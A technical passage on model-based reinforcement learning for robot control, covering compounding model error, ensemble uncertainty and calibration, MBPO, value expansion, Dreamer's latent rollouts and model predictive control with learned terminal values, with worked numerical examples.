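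Another option is a multi-step model, which takes a sequence of actions and predicts all the states that follow. It never uses its own predictions as inputs within the sequence, but Luo and colleagues note that the function it must learn can be much more complex. They also describe limiting the model so that one step stretches the distance between two states by at most a factor K. If each prediction adds an error of at most ε, the error after n steps is then at most ε(1 + K + … + Kⁿ⁻¹). With K = 0.9, this bound never exceeds 10ε, but with K = 2 it reaches 1,023ε after ten steps. The limit helps only if the real system also satisfies it. The scalar system doubles every distance, so a model with K below 2 cannot represent it.

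The reward function can also fail in rollouts. An impossible image has no true reward, so even a reward function that is correct for every real state could give it any value. In *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model*, Talvitie (2018) also trains the reward function on states from the model's rollouts, using the reward that the real system produced at the same step. If the real bullet hit a bullseye, the reward function learns to give the model's distorted image the same 20 points.

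### Confidence bands and ensemble disagreement

For a Gaussian process, the usual 95% confidence band is the prediction plus or minus two standard deviations. Take one data point, with σ_f = 1, ℓ = 1 and a noise variance of 0.01. At distance d from the point, the variance of the prediction, leaving out the noise, is

1 − exp(−d²)/1.01

The band is ±0.20 at the data point, ±0.96 half a unit away and ±1.59 one unit away. Three units away it is ±2.00, the same as with no data.

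The band depends on the assumption that the dynamics are smooth. With a length-scale of 3 instead of 1, the band one unit away shrinks from ±1.59 to ±0.68, even though no measurement has been added there. If a robot's foot meets the ground within that distance, the force on it changes abruptly and the outcome can lie far outside the band. Training on data from a foot in the air could well produce a long length-scale, and therefore a narrow band where the ground begins. For this reason, Chua and colleagues consider common kernels unsuitable for robots that make contact with objects.

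For an ensemble, the estimate of epistemic uncertainty is the disagreement between its members. Suppose five networks predict the next value of one state variable:

| Predictions | Mean | Spread (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.06 |
| 0.2, 1.9, 1.0, −0.5, 2.4 | 1.0 | 1.06 |
| 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

A controller that used only the mean would treat all three cases alike. The spread of 1.06 shows that the data do not determine the answer. The networks tend to agree where data are plentiful, because they fit the same points, and to disagree elsewhere, because their training samples differ. But if the true value in the last case is 3.0, all five networks are wrong by 2.0 and the spread does not reveal the error. This can happen when the networks share a gap in their training data, for example because all the data came from a dry floor and the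 robot is now on a wet one.

Disagreement among the networks is separate from the variance that each one predicts. If all five predict a mean of 1.0 with σ = 0.5, their predictions indicate a noisy system but no lack of data.

PETS carries both kinds of uncertainty through a rollout by simulating many copies of the state, called particles, and assigning each to one of the networks. In one version, a particle keeps its network throughout, because the real dynamics do not change from step to step. If one network overestimates the state by 1% at each step and another underestimates it by 1%, their particles are about 10% too high or too low after ten steps. If particles instead switch networks at random at each step, the errors partly cancel and the typical deviation is only about 3%, which understates how wrong a fixed model could be.

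### Checking the estimate against real data

An uncertainty estimate is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that its 95% intervals contain the true value 95% of the time. An engineer can test this by running the model on held-out trajectories and counting how often the real state falls inside the interval. If the intervals are too narrow by a constant factor, the engineer can multiply their widths by that factor. Scaling doesn't help when all members of an ensemble agree on a wrong answer, because the interval then has zero width.

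*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that good average calibration can hide failures in rare cases. Suppose 100 of 10,000 test transitions are near-falls. If the intervals contain 9,455 of the 9,900 ordinary outcomes but only 45 of the near-falls, overall coverage is exactly 95%, yet the intervals miss 55 of the 100 cases that matter most for safety. The paper also recommends measuring coverage and disagreement at each rollout depth, because one-step averages do not show how they change with depth.

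Tests of a model's uncertainty estimates need enough independent runs. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) compares predicted and observed coverage for a robotic world model at different horizons. In a test on four trajectories of 400 steps, the ensemble's uncertainty ranked one-step errors no better than chance, with the right ordering in 23 of 45 dimensions. Steps within a trajectory are not independent, so four trajectories provide little evidence for or against the estimate.

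### Why uncertainty estimates can fail in latent models

When an ensemble predicts measured states, its members usually disagree more as a rollout becomes less accurate. Berger and colleagues tested whether this also holds for Dreamer's latent model. They trained Dreamer on four simulated tasks (a pole on a cart, a running cheetah, a hopping leg and a walker), with five training runs of a million steps each. They then trained five additional networks to predict the next latent state and used the networks' disagreement as the uncertainty estimate.

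For each training run, the researchers chose the ten starting states with the lowest disagreement and the ten with the highest. From each state they made ten rollouts of 50 steps. They used a decoder to translate the latent states into body positions and compared these with the positions the simulator produced for the same actions. As a control, they made rollouts in which the encoder received a new image at every step.

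Without new images, the position error grew along rollouts from both familiar and unfamiliar starting states. Disagreement stayed low throughout the rollouts from familiar states, while in those from unfamiliar states it started high but soon fell to the same low level. A monitor based only on the latest disagreement would therefore rate the end of a rollout from an unfamiliar state as more reliable than the beginning, although the end was less accurate. A monitor based on the highest disagreement so far would still flag the rollouts from unfamiliar states, but it would miss the errors that grew in those from familiar states.

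Berger and colleagues suggest that the latent model's rollouts drift towards an attractor, a region where the five networks have plenty of training data and agree on the next state, even though the real robot is in a different one. By contrast, an ensemble trained on measured states became unstable from an unfamiliar starting state, but its networks disagreed strongly, which made the problem visible.

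The drift also biases the reward predictions. Across 5,000 rollouts, the model without new images systematically predicted higher rewards than the simulator gave for the same actions. The researchers think this is because the familiar states are mostly ones in which the trained policy was doing well. When the model received a new image at every step, its reward predictions were accurate.

The evidence that error grows while disagreement stays low is stronger than the evidence for the attractor. Berger and colleagues inferred the attractor from two-dimensional plots of the latent states and describe it as an observation, not a definitive finding. Their decoder also adds some error because it reconstructs positions imperfectly, but this alone would not explain why the error grows over a rollout.

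*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) found a related limit in a different family of latent models. Disagreement ranked prediction errors fairly well when actions came from the task policy, with a correlation of 0.678. Under random actions the correlation was 0.027, too weak to be conclusive. Predicted trajectories again moved towards the training data, but they did not show the full attractor pattern that the researchers had specified in advance. Combining disagreement with a measure of how close the input was to the training data ranked errors better than disagreement alone.

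## Learning the value function from imagined transitions

A trained dynamics model can generate transitions for training a critic. Researchers call these transitions imagined or synthetic because they did not occur in the real system. The main procedures differ in where the rollouts start, how long they run and how much real data the critic also trains on.

### Fitted value iteration

Value iteration on a grid updates every state separately. Fitted value iteration updates only a sample of states, and the critic fills in the rest:

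1. Draw a few thousand states from the region where the controller will operate.
2. For each state, use the model to predict the next state under each candidate action, and compute r + γV(s′) with the current critic.
3. Take the largest of these numbers as the state's target.
4. Fit the critic to the targets by least squares.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the critic stops changing.

If the model is stochastic, step 2 averages over several sampled next states. The calculation needs no real data beyond the model's training data.

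The learned value function is correct for the model, which may differ from the real system. For example, suppose the real system is the undiscounted scalar system x′ = 2x + bu with b = 1, but the model has b = 1.2. Fitted value iteration, minimizing costs instead of maximizing rewards, converges to V = 3.29x² and the control u = −1.38x. On the real system, this control has a cost of 4.74x², which is 44% more than V predicts. Sampling more states or running more iterations doesn't remove this difference.

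The fitting step can also fail when the model is exact. Suppose state A leads to state B, B leads back to itself, and neither gives any reward, so both values are zero. The critic has one parameter w and assigns the value w to A and 2w to B. Starting from w = 1 with γ = 0.99, the target for both states is 1.98. Least squares then sets w to 1.19, the next round gives 1.41, and the estimates grow without limit. The Bellman update shrinks the error by a factor of γ, but the fit enlarges it by more. A critic that only averages the targets of nearby states cannot enlarge errors, though it needs far more sample states when the state has many variables.

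Sampling states from the whole region has another drawback, because some of them may be far from any recorded data.

### Dyna and short branched rollouts

Dyna avoids such states by starting its imagined transitions from states the real system has already visited. In a maze experiment in the 1996 survey *Reinforcement Learning*, Dyna found an optimal policy after 62,000 real steps, while Q-learning, a model-free method, took 531,000. Dyna used more computation, making about 3.1 million value updates, nearly six times as many as Q-learning.

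Janner, Fu and colleagues, in *When to Trust Your Model* (2019), adapted the idea to robots with continuous states and actions. Their method, Model-Based Policy Optimization (MBPO), works as follows:

1. Train an ensemble of probabilistic networks on all recorded transitions to predict the next state and the reward.
2. Take a step on the real system with the current policy and record it.
3. Draw recorded states at random. From each one, run the model for k steps under the current policy, picking a network at random for each prediction, and store the imagined transitions.
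4. Update the critic and the policy many times with Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), using mostly imagined transitions.
5. Return to step 2, and retrain the model at regular intervals.

Several earlier methods started every rollout at the beginning of the task. Such a rollout reaches step 900 only after 899 predictions, each of which adds error. A branched rollout can start from a state recorded at step 900, so a single prediction is enough to generate a transition there.

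On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, MBPO performed as well after 300,000 steps as SAC did after 3 million. MBPO learned to control the one-legged Hopper in the equivalent of 14 minutes of real time. These results are averages over five training runs.

MBPO seems to learn faster than SAC mostly because of its imagined data rather than its extra updates. It makes 20 to 40 updates per real step, far more than SAC usually does. But when Janner and colleagues ran SAC on Hopper with similar numbers of updates and no model, SAC learned only slightly faster than usual.

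They also varied the rollout length k on Hopper. The best schedule raised k from 1 to 15 during training, but keeping k at 1 preserved much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps gave worse policies than short ones, although the model was still fairly accurate at that length. Rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate to learn from.

Janner and colleagues' experiments gave stronger support for using the model than their theory did. Taken literally, their first worst-case bound for branched rollouts implies that the best rollout length is k = 0, which means not using the model at all. The bound assumes that the model's error grows quickly as the policy moves away from the one that collected the data. They then measured this growth and found that it was slower with more training data. When the measured rate replaces the assumed one, the best length under the bound can be short but above zero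 if the model is accurate enough.

### When imagined data make learning worse

The MBPO experiments used tasks from OpenAI Gym, a collection of simulated benchmarks. The DeepMind Control Suite has similar tasks and the same physics engine, so a method that works on one might be expected to work on the other. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2024), in *Stealing That Free Lunch*, tested this on six Gym tasks and fifteen Control Suite tasks, with six training runs per task. Their version of MBPO generated 400 one-step rollouts per real step and trained on batches that were 95% imagined transitions.

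MBPO consistently learned faster than SAC on the Gym tasks. But on six of the fifteen Control Suite tasks, MBPO never did better than a random policy, while SAC with the same settings and no imagined data improved from the start. Aligned Latent Models, which trains its policy on latent rollouts, failed on the same six tasks but performed well when the researchers trained its policy on real transitions instead. The researchers also tried 174 settings of MBPO on two of the tasks, over 441 runs, and found none that worked reliably.

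The learned models predicted poorly on the six tasks where MBPO failed. Their error, as a percentage of the true next observation and reward, settled above 25% on all six and above 100% on the two hopper tasks, compared with well below 25% on the Gym tasks. To test whether better predictions would be enough, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil replaced the learned model with the simulator. MBPO then improved on tasks where it had failed completely, but on four of the six tasks tested this way it still did not consistently learn faster than SAC.

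In a follow-up, *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL*, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025) traced much of the failure to two details of the model's training. The first is that MBPO's networks predict the state and the reward together, and training can neglect the reward when the two differ greatly in scale. On a task in which a simulated humanoid has to stand up, real rewards lay between 0 and 1, but the model predicted rewards near zero.

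For example, if the true reward is 0.8 at every step and γ is 0.99, the true value is 80. If 95% of the training transitions are labelled with a reward of 0 and the rest with 0.8, the average reward is 0.04 and the critic learns a value of 4. More rollouts would not help, because they repeat the same error. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, prove a related result for a basic method of policy training. Random reward errors that average to zero add noise, which shrinks as the number of rollouts grows. A systematic reward error, however, can push the policy in the wrong direction no matter how many rollouts it trains on.

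The second detail was that MBPO predicts the change in state, as PILCO does, instead of the next state. On the humanoid task, this made the networks' predicted variance much larger, so the imagined next states were unreliable. The fix is to rescale the state and reward targets separately and predict the next state directly. With both changes, MBPO beat SAC on five of the seven Control Suite tasks that the follow-up counts as failures, and it kept its performance on Gym. Making only one of the changes left performance low.

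The two remaining unsolved tasks both involve the hopper, whose observations include a contact sensor whose reading jumps when the foot touches the ground. A Gaussian prediction has only one peak, so it fits such a signal badly. Removing the sensor let the repaired method match SAC at standing but not at hopping.

Some of the diagnostic measurements come from a single training run, so the explanation is less certain than the performance improvement, which held over six runs per task. The explanation is also hard to reconcile with the earlier test, in which even an exact model did not reliably beat SAC. The two sets of tasks only partly overlap, which may partly explain the discrepancy. The researchers called the gap between the benchmarks fundamental in 2024, but their own later fix shows that it was not fundamental on most of the failed tasks.

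Barkley and Fridovich-Keil tested two methods derived from MBPO that reject or penalise imagined transitions when the model is uncertain. Both failed on the humanoid task until they received the same repair. This matters for safety because it shows that an uncertainty check cannot be relied on to catch a badly trained reward model.

### Using the model only in the target

MBPO's critic still learns from one-step targets, r + γV(s′). A longer rollout gives it more imagined states to train on, but each target looks no further ahead. Value expansion uses the model the other way round. The critic trains on recorded states and actions, and the model only extends the target:

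1. Take a recorded transition from s to s′ with action a and reward r.
2. From s′, run the model for H steps under the current policy, which gives predicted rewards r̂₁ to r̂_H and a final state ŝ.
3. Compute the target y = r + γr̂₁ + … + γᴴr̂_H + γᴴ⁺¹V(ŝ).
4. Move the critic's estimate for s and a towards y.

With H = 0, this target is the ordinary model-free one. Feinberg and colleagues proposed the method in 2018 as model-based value expansion (MVE). Buckman and colleagues published STEVE the same year. It blends targets of several lengths according to how uncertain each one is.

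Suppose the recorded step and two model steps each give a reward of 1, and the critic values the final state at 50. With γ = 0.99, the target is

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ × 50 = 2.97 + 48.51 ≈ 51.5

If the critic's estimate of 50 is too high by 20, the target is too high by 0.99³ × 20 = 19.4, so a three-step rollout removes only 3% of the error. With a 200-step rollout, the target would be too high by 0.99²⁰⁰ × 20 = 2.7, because a long rollout makes the target depend much less on the critic.

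Longer rollouts also accumulate more model error. Suppose the predicted reward is exact at first but becomes too high by a further 0.01 at each step, as the imagined state drifts away from the real one. After discounting, these errors add 0.03 to the target over three steps and 59 over 200 steps, while the longer rollout reduces the critic's error by only 17. Before discounting, each extra step removes 0.2 (1%) of the critic's error and adds a reward error of 0.01 times the number of steps so far. These amounts are equal at 20 steps, the best length in this example, where the total error is 18.0, only slightly better than the 19.4 at three steps.

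Short expansions can still speed up learning because the critic bootstraps repeatedly. With γ = 0.99 and an exact model, five-step targets reduce the critic's error by a factor of 100 in about 92 rounds of bootstrapping, compared with about 460 for one-step targets.

If model error were the main obstacle, long expansions should help when the model is exact. Palenicek, Lutter and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods* by using the simulator as the model. They added value expansion to SAC on five simulated control tasks, with H from 0 to 30 and nine training runs per setting, and then repeated the experiment with a learned ensemble.

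Performance stopped improving at about H = 5 with either model. With the exact model, the best final performance was about 20% higher than with plain SAC, while the learned model brought no considerable gain. On four small video games, where the researchers used a different learning algorithm, value expansion gave no benefit even with the exact model.

They also compared the method with Retrace, which builds multi-step targets from recorded sequences and gives less weight to actions that the current policy would be less likely to take. Retrace, which needs no model, learned about as fast as value expansion with the learned model and ran up to 15 times faster at H = 5.

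Palenicek and colleagues looked for the cause and ruled out several candidates. Longer rollouts made the targets much noisier, but removing the noise did not bring the gains back. Changing the discount factor made no difference on the one task where they tried it. The average target was almost the same at every rollout length, which suggests that the critic was already about right on average for the recorded states, leaving longer rollouts little to correct. The result may not carry over to a critic with a large systematic error. Even the longest rollouts tested would leave most of such an error in the target, since with γ = 0.99, 74% of any error in the terminal value remains after 30 steps.

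The same study also used rollouts to train the policy, by calculating the gradient of the predicted rewards with respect to the policy's parameters. Longer rollouts often harmed this training, even with the exact model. The gradient calculation multiplies the effects of successive steps, and in an unstable system the product grows quickly. In the scalar system without control, a small change in the state grows about a millionfold in 20 steps. On a simulated running robot, the spread of the gradients grew sharply, starting at H = 3 with the exact model and H = 20 with the learned one.

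Palenicek and colleagues left Dyna-style methods out of their study because they thought it obvious that these methods benefit from a perfect model. The simulator test by Barkley and Fridovich-Keil shows that, on some tasks, the benefit is smaller than this assumption suggests.

### Critics trained on latent rollouts

Dreamer's rollouts stay in the latent space, which makes them cheap to run. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), which describes the second version, reports simulating 2,500 of them in parallel on one graphics processor. Training the critic and the policy takes four steps:

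1. Use the encoder to turn recorded images and actions into latent states.
2. From each of these states, let the policy choose actions and the transition model predict the following latent states, the rewards and whether the task continues.
3. Compute a target for every state in the rollout, working backwards from the last one.
4. Train the critic to predict the targets, and train the policy to choose actions that raise them.

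Meanwhile the policy also acts on the real system, and the new recordings go into further training of the model.

The targets are λ-returns, which avoid having to pick a single rollout length. For a rollout that ends in state s_H,

R_t = r_t + γc_t[ (1 − λ)V(s_{t+1}) + λR_{t+1} ], with R_H = V(s_H)

The continuation flag c_t is 0 if the task ends after step t and 1 otherwise, so the targets include no rewards from after a predicted fall. Each target extends one step ahead when λ = 0 and uses all the rewards up to the end of the rollout when λ = 1. A λ between 0 and 1 gives a weighted average of the targets of every length.

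In the earlier example, suppose the critic assigns 50 to all three future states and λ is 0.95. Working backwards gives

R₂ = 1 + 0.99 × 50 = 50.50

R₁ = 1 + 0.99(0.05 × 50 + 0.95 × 50.50) = 50.97

R₀ = 1 + 0.99(0.05 × 50 + 0.95 × 50.97) = 51.41

The three-step target of 51.49 has 90.25% of the weight in this result, and the one-step and two-step targets share the rest. The formula in the DreamerV3 preprint has V(s_t) where *Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models* (2022) and *R2-Dreamer* (2026) have V(s_{t+1}), so anyone who programs this from the preprint should check the index.

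*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis et al., 2023) sets γ to 0.997 and λ to 0.95 and uses rollouts of 16 states. The effective horizon is 333 steps, so the rollout covers only a small part of it and the critic has to estimate the value of the rest. If the critic overestimated every state's value by 20, the target for the first state would still be too high by about 19.4. The policy can also learn to end its rollouts in states whose value the critic overestimates.

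DreamerV3 has several safeguards against a critic that trains on its own errors. The critic and the reward predictor initially output zero, because random initial outputs can predict large rewards that do not exist. A penalty keeps the critic close to a slowly moving average of its earlier versions. The critic also trains on recorded sequences with their real rewards, at 0.3 times the weight of the imagined ones, which helps when rewards are hard to predict. The policy trains only on imagined rollouts.

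*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, reports that DreamerV3 outperformed specialised methods across more than 150 tasks with a single configuration. According to the preprint, it set new records on 18 control tasks with measured states within 500,000 steps, and on 20 with images within one million. It was also the first algorithm to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human data or a designed sequence of easier tasks. Collecting a diamond requires finding 12 items in order, and all the trained agents collected one within 100 million steps.

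These results show that a controller can learn well from latent rollouts, including on the Control Suite, where MBPO failed. It is less clear how much the rollouts contributed, because Hafner and colleagues compared Dreamer with different algorithms, and their ablation tests removed stabilising techniques or parts of the model's training signal but kept the imagined rollouts. Performance depended mostly on the signal from reconstructing the inputs, so part of Dreamer's advantage may come from a good representation of the state rather than from the extra transitions.

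According to Timor and colleagues, Dreamer 4, also from 2025, extends the approach to long tasks learned offline, meaning that the controller learns from a fixed set of recordings and cannot try its policy on the real system during training. When DreamerV3 overestimates the value of an action, it will probably take that action and record the worse-than-predicted result. An offline learner cannot correct its estimates this way before deployment.

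### Choosing a procedure

Fitted value iteration suits systems with a few measured variables and a model that is accurate throughout the operating region, such as one built largely from known physics. An engineer can then inspect the value function over the whole region. The engineer should choose a critic that cannot diverge, or at least watch for value estimates that keep growing from round to round.

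For a robot with more variables, all of them measured, a model-free algorithm such as SAC is the natural starting point. It tests whether the task is learnable and gives a baseline for judging the model. If SAC needs too much real data, the next option is MBPO with one-step rollouts, with the reward and state targets scaled separately. Before training a critic on imagined data, the engineer should compare predicted with recorded rewards, which would have revealed the failure on the humanoid task. Predicting the change in state works well in some systems and badly in others, so it is worth testing against predicting the next state directly. Longer rollouts are justified only if they improve performance on the real system.

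Value expansion is the more cautious choice when the model may be inaccurate, because the critic trains on recorded states and the first reward in each target is real. There is little reason to roll the model out beyond five steps, and Retrace may do as well without any model. For camera images, Dreamer-style latent rollouts have the strongest record, but the engineer cannot read the predicted states directly. A critic trained by any of these procedures can also supply the terminal value for a planner that looks a few steps ahead while the system runs.

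Published scores do not reliably predict how well a method will work on a new system. MBPO's results on Gym did not carry over to similar robots in the same physics engine, and nearly all the comparisons above measure reward in simulation rather than how often a robot fell or broke a limit. A direct check is to run the policy and compare the critic's estimate at the start of each run with the discounted reward that followed. With γ = 0.99, a run of 500 steps captures more than 99% of the infinite-horizon total if the reward is steady. If the critic's estimates are consistently too high, a longer target or more real data in each batch may correct them.

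## Planning a few steps ahead with a learned terminal value

A critic gives a rough estimate of the whole future, while a dynamics model can predict the next few steps fairly accurately. Model predictive control (MPC) uses both while the system runs. At every time step, the controller repeats the same procedure:

1. Observe the current state s₀.
2. Search for the H actions that maximise r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᴴ⁻¹r_{H−1} + γᴴV(s_H). The model predicts the states and rewards, and the critic supplies V(s_H).
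3. Execute the first action.
4. Discard the other actions and start again from the next observed state.

H is the planning horizon, and V(s_H) is the terminal value, which represents all reward after the plan ends. Replanning limits the effect of prediction errors because each plan starts from an observed state instead of a predicted one. Process engineers introduced MPC in the 1970s. Control engineers have traditionally designed the terminal cost by hand.

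In the scalar example, x′ = 2x + u with step cost x² + u², a one-step plan without a terminal cost uses no control, because control raises the current step's cost and only reduces later ones. The state then doubles at every step. A two-step plan gives u = −x, which keeps the state constant, and a three-step plan gives u = −1.5x, which halves it. A one-step plan with a terminal cost of 3x² also gives u = −1.5x. Each extra planning step has the same effect as a round of value iteration on the terminal cost, so here the terminal cost replaces two planning steps.

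A controller can perform well even when its terminal cost is quite inaccurate. The estimate 3x² is 29% below the optimal 4.24x², but the resulting controller has a total cost of 4.33x², only 2% above the optimum. Bertsekas explains this by showing that planning with an approximate value function amounts to one step of Newton's method on the Bellman equation, which sharply reduces small errors. Large errors can still cause failure. With a terminal cost of x², for example, the controller leaves the deviation constant. Bertsekas's argument also assumes an exact model.

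### From POLO to TD-MPC2

Christopher Atkeson combined local planning with a global value function in 1993. In 2018, Lowrey, Rajeswaran and colleagues presented POLO ("plan online, learn offline"), which trained a value function alongside the planner but assumed that the controller already had an accurate model. LOOP ("learning off-policy with online planning"), by Sikchi, Zhou and Held, also learned the model. It trained its value function with a model-free algorithm and kept the planner's actions close to those of a learned policy.

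TD-MPC2 plans inside the latent model that it trains without an image decoder. It uses a search method called model predictive path integral control (MPPI), which needs no gradients:

1. The encoder turns the current observation into a latent state.
2. The planner generates 512 sequences of three actions. A policy network proposes 24 of them, and the rest come from a Gaussian distribution centred on the previous plan, shifted by one step.
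3. The model predicts the rewards and the final latent state for each sequence, and the critic adds the terminal value.
4. The planner moves the Gaussian towards a weighted average of the 64 best sequences and samples again, six times in all, or eight for robots with many joints.
5. The controller executes the first action and stores the transition. The stored data train the encoder, the model, the critic and the policy network.

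One decision takes 512 × 6 × 3 = 9,216 model predictions. In *Dream-MPC*, Spieler and Behnke (2026) measured about 21 milliseconds per decision on a desktop graphics processor, or nearly fifty decisions a second.

With γ = 0.99 and a constant reward, the three planned steps contribute only 3% of the total value, and the critic estimates the rest.

### What a longer plan gains and loses

LOOP came with a bound on how much total reward a planner can lose compared with the best possible policy. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TD-M(PC)²*, restate it as

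J* − J_H ≤ 2/(1−γᴴ) × [ C + ε_p/2 + γᴴε_v ]

C = ε_m × [ R_max(γ + 2γ² + … + (H−1)γᴴ⁻¹) + HγᴴV_max ]

J* is the expected total reward of the best policy, and J_H is that of the planner. The bound has a separate term for each of three errors:

- ε_m is the model error. It is the largest total variation distance, over all states and actions, between the model's distribution of next states and the real one. This distance is half the summed absolute difference between two probability distributions, so it is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.
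- ε_p is the planner error, the amount by which the search falls short of the best plan.
- ε_v is the value error, the largest difference between the critic and the optimal value function.

R_max is the largest possible reward and V_max is the largest value the critic can output. After t steps, the predicted distribution of states can be wrong by up to tε_m, so the predicted reward can be wrong by up to tε_mR_max and the terminal value by up to Hε_mV_max. The factor of 2 arises because the planner can underestimate the best plan and overestimate the one it chooses. Dividing by 1−γᴴ accounts for the loss recurring every H steps.

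Suppose γ is 0.99, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the critic's output never exceeds 10. Let the model error be 0.0001, the value error 0.01 and the search perfect. The largest possible loss is then:

| H | From model error | From value error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 1.98 | 2.18 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.47 |
| 30 | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.95 |

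The total is lowest at about 15 steps. As in value expansion, a longer plan relies less on the critic and more on the model.

The result depends on V_max. If the critic can output values up to the theoretical maximum of R_max/(1−γ), here 100, the model term is the same for every H, and the bound always favours a longer plan. In practice, the difficulty of searching longer plans also limits H. A humanoid robot with 61 action variables needs 183 numbers for a three-step plan and 610 for a ten-step plan, and the same number of samples covers the larger space much more sparsely. The bound is also a worst case over all states, so designers normally choose H by experiment.

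Even a critic that is accurate for real states can mislead the planner, because the planner applies it to predicted ones. In *Valdi*, Lindenberg and Chitta (2026) compared the critic's value for a predicted state with its value for the state that a simulated racing car actually reached. With a deterministic model similar to TD-MPC's, the predicted state had a higher value, by an average of 0.62 after one step and 3.65 after five. With a diffusion model, which generates the whole sequence of latent states together from random noise, the gap grew from 1.53 to 3.52. These are preliminary results from two training runs of each system. Part of the gap may come from replanning, since the car's later actions could differ from the planned ones.

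### Planning with known dynamics

Jordana and colleagues gave their controller the equations of motion, so their experiments largely isolate the effect of value error from that of model error. They trained the critic by fitted value iteration, but computed each target from an optimised plan of several steps instead of one. The plans also had to satisfy hard constraints, which are limits the optimiser may not violate to reduce cost.

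Their simplest test was a pendulum whose motor was too weak to lift it in one movement, so it had to swing back and forth. Training on ten-step plans took less than three minutes. Jordana and colleagues then ran the controller with the same critic and different planning horizons:

| Planning horizon | Total cost |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.57 |
| 10 | 4.50 |
| 20 | 4.41 |

The 20-step plan lowered the cost by 3.5%. The gain is small because the critic was already good enough for a one-step plan to swing the pendulum up.

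They also simulated a robot arm from 1,000 random starting states, and again longer plans reduced the cost. They trained a second critic directly on near-exact values computed with very long plans, and it performed only slightly better than the critic from value iteration. This suggests that most of the remaining error came from the network's limited capacity rather than from bootstrapping.

In a test on a real KUKA arm, the controller had to move the arm between two targets on either side of a thin rod. It planned half a second ahead, a hundred times a second. Without a terminal value, the arm got stuck trying to pass under the rod. When the critic provided the terminal value, the arm went over the rod, although this route was worse at first under the controller's objective.

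The researchers then moved the rod into orientations that were not in the critic's training data. The critic's errors sometimes kept the arm from getting around the rod and finishing its task, but the known dynamics and hard distance constraints prevented a collision. With a learned model, the constraints would apply to predicted positions, so the arm could hit the rod even when the plan showed a safe distance.

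Even with known dynamics, the arm slightly violated the distance limits in another test, where it followed a moving target, because the optimiser sometimes ran out of time before fully solving the problem. The arm did not touch the rod because the limits included a small safety margin around it.

### A truck in simulated traffic

In *Learned Terminal Costs for Short-Horizon Model Predictive Control of Autonomous Trucks*, Hamze, Houshmand and colleagues (2026) tested a planner whose model was wrong about how traffic moves. In the model, the other vehicles kept their lane and current acceleration, but in the simulator they changed lanes and reacted to the truck. The researchers trained a critic in the simulator, then compared planning with the critic as the terminal cost to planning with no terminal cost, across 100 drives of up to five minutes. Each planning step covered 0.2 seconds.

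| Planning steps | Drives with a collision, no terminal cost | Drives with a collision, learned terminal cost | Cost per step, no terminal cost | Cost per step, learned terminal cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 0% | 234,519 | 1,475 |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 1,769 | 585 |
| 3 | 0% | 0% | 830 | 329 |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 1,259 | 979 |
| 5 | 0% | 1% | 754 | 1,872 |

The one-step planner without a terminal cost held its speed until it was too close to the vehicle ahead. The learned terminal cost prevented this by assigning a high cost to states close to a slow vehicle.

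With the learned terminal cost, the average cost was lowest for three-step plans and rose for longer ones. This fits the idea that longer plans rely more on an inaccurate model, but the evidence is weak. At three steps, the standard deviation between drives was 1,488, more than four times the mean. The five-step result includes one collision, which carries a very large penalty. Without sensor noise, two-step plans had the lowest cost, 257, and three-step plans had one collision.

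Clearer evidence against long predictions comes from a test in which Hamze and colleagues replaced the critic with a simulation of a simple driving policy. After a three-step plan, simulating 10 further steps led to collisions in 1% of drives, and simulating 20 led to collisions in 4%. The pattern was the same for two-, four- and five-step plans.

The learned terminal cost was also slow to compute. Planning three steps ahead with it took 92 milliseconds, while planning five steps ahead without a terminal cost took 18. Both were within the 200 milliseconds available.

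The critic and the planner also have to use the same objective. When the researchers weighted speed differently in the critic's training than in the planner, driving got worse, because the terminal cost no longer had the same units as the step costs.

### When the planner and the critic follow different policies

TD-MPC2 has two policies, a planner and a policy network. The planner chooses the actions on the real system, so it determines which transitions enter the training data. But the critic's targets assume that the policy network will choose the next action, so the critic learns the value of following the policy network. Lin and colleagues call this policy mismatch. If the critic overestimates an action that the policy network prefers and the planner avoids, the controller never records that action's real result, and the error can persist.

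They illustrate this with a small network of states that has two starting points and two end states, one of which the critic overestimates. From the left starting point, a one-step planner always picks the best route, so it never visits the overestimated state and never corrects the error. Starting from the right, the planner then follows the wrong estimate to the worse end state. A controller that simply followed the critic would have visited the overestimated state early and corrected its value.

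To measure the error in TD-MPC2, the researchers compared the critic's estimate at the start of an episode with the average discounted return over 100 episodes in which the policy network acted alone:

| Task | Action variables | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, standing | 4 | 15% |
| Dog, trotting | 36 | 231% |
| Humanoid, walking over slopes | 61 | 746% |
| Humanoid, running | 61 | 2,159% |

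An overestimate of 2,159% means the critic's estimate is nearly 23 times the true value. The percentage is this high partly because the policy network does badly on its own. When Spieler and Behnke ran TD-MPC2 on the same humanoid running task, it scored 136 with the planner and 8 with only the policy network. The true value is then small, so even a moderate error is many times larger than it.

Lin and colleagues argue that the mismatch gets worse during training, because errors in the critic widen the gap between the planner and the policy network, which leaves more of the critic's errors uncorrected. Their theorem gives only an upper limit on this gap. With γ = 0.99 and H = 3, the limit allows the gap to grow by a factor of about 66 each round, but it doesn't show that the gap grows. Their experiment on the running humanoid is more informative. The overestimate grew steadily over two million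 steps with one-step plans, while with three-step plans it grew faster at first and then slowed.

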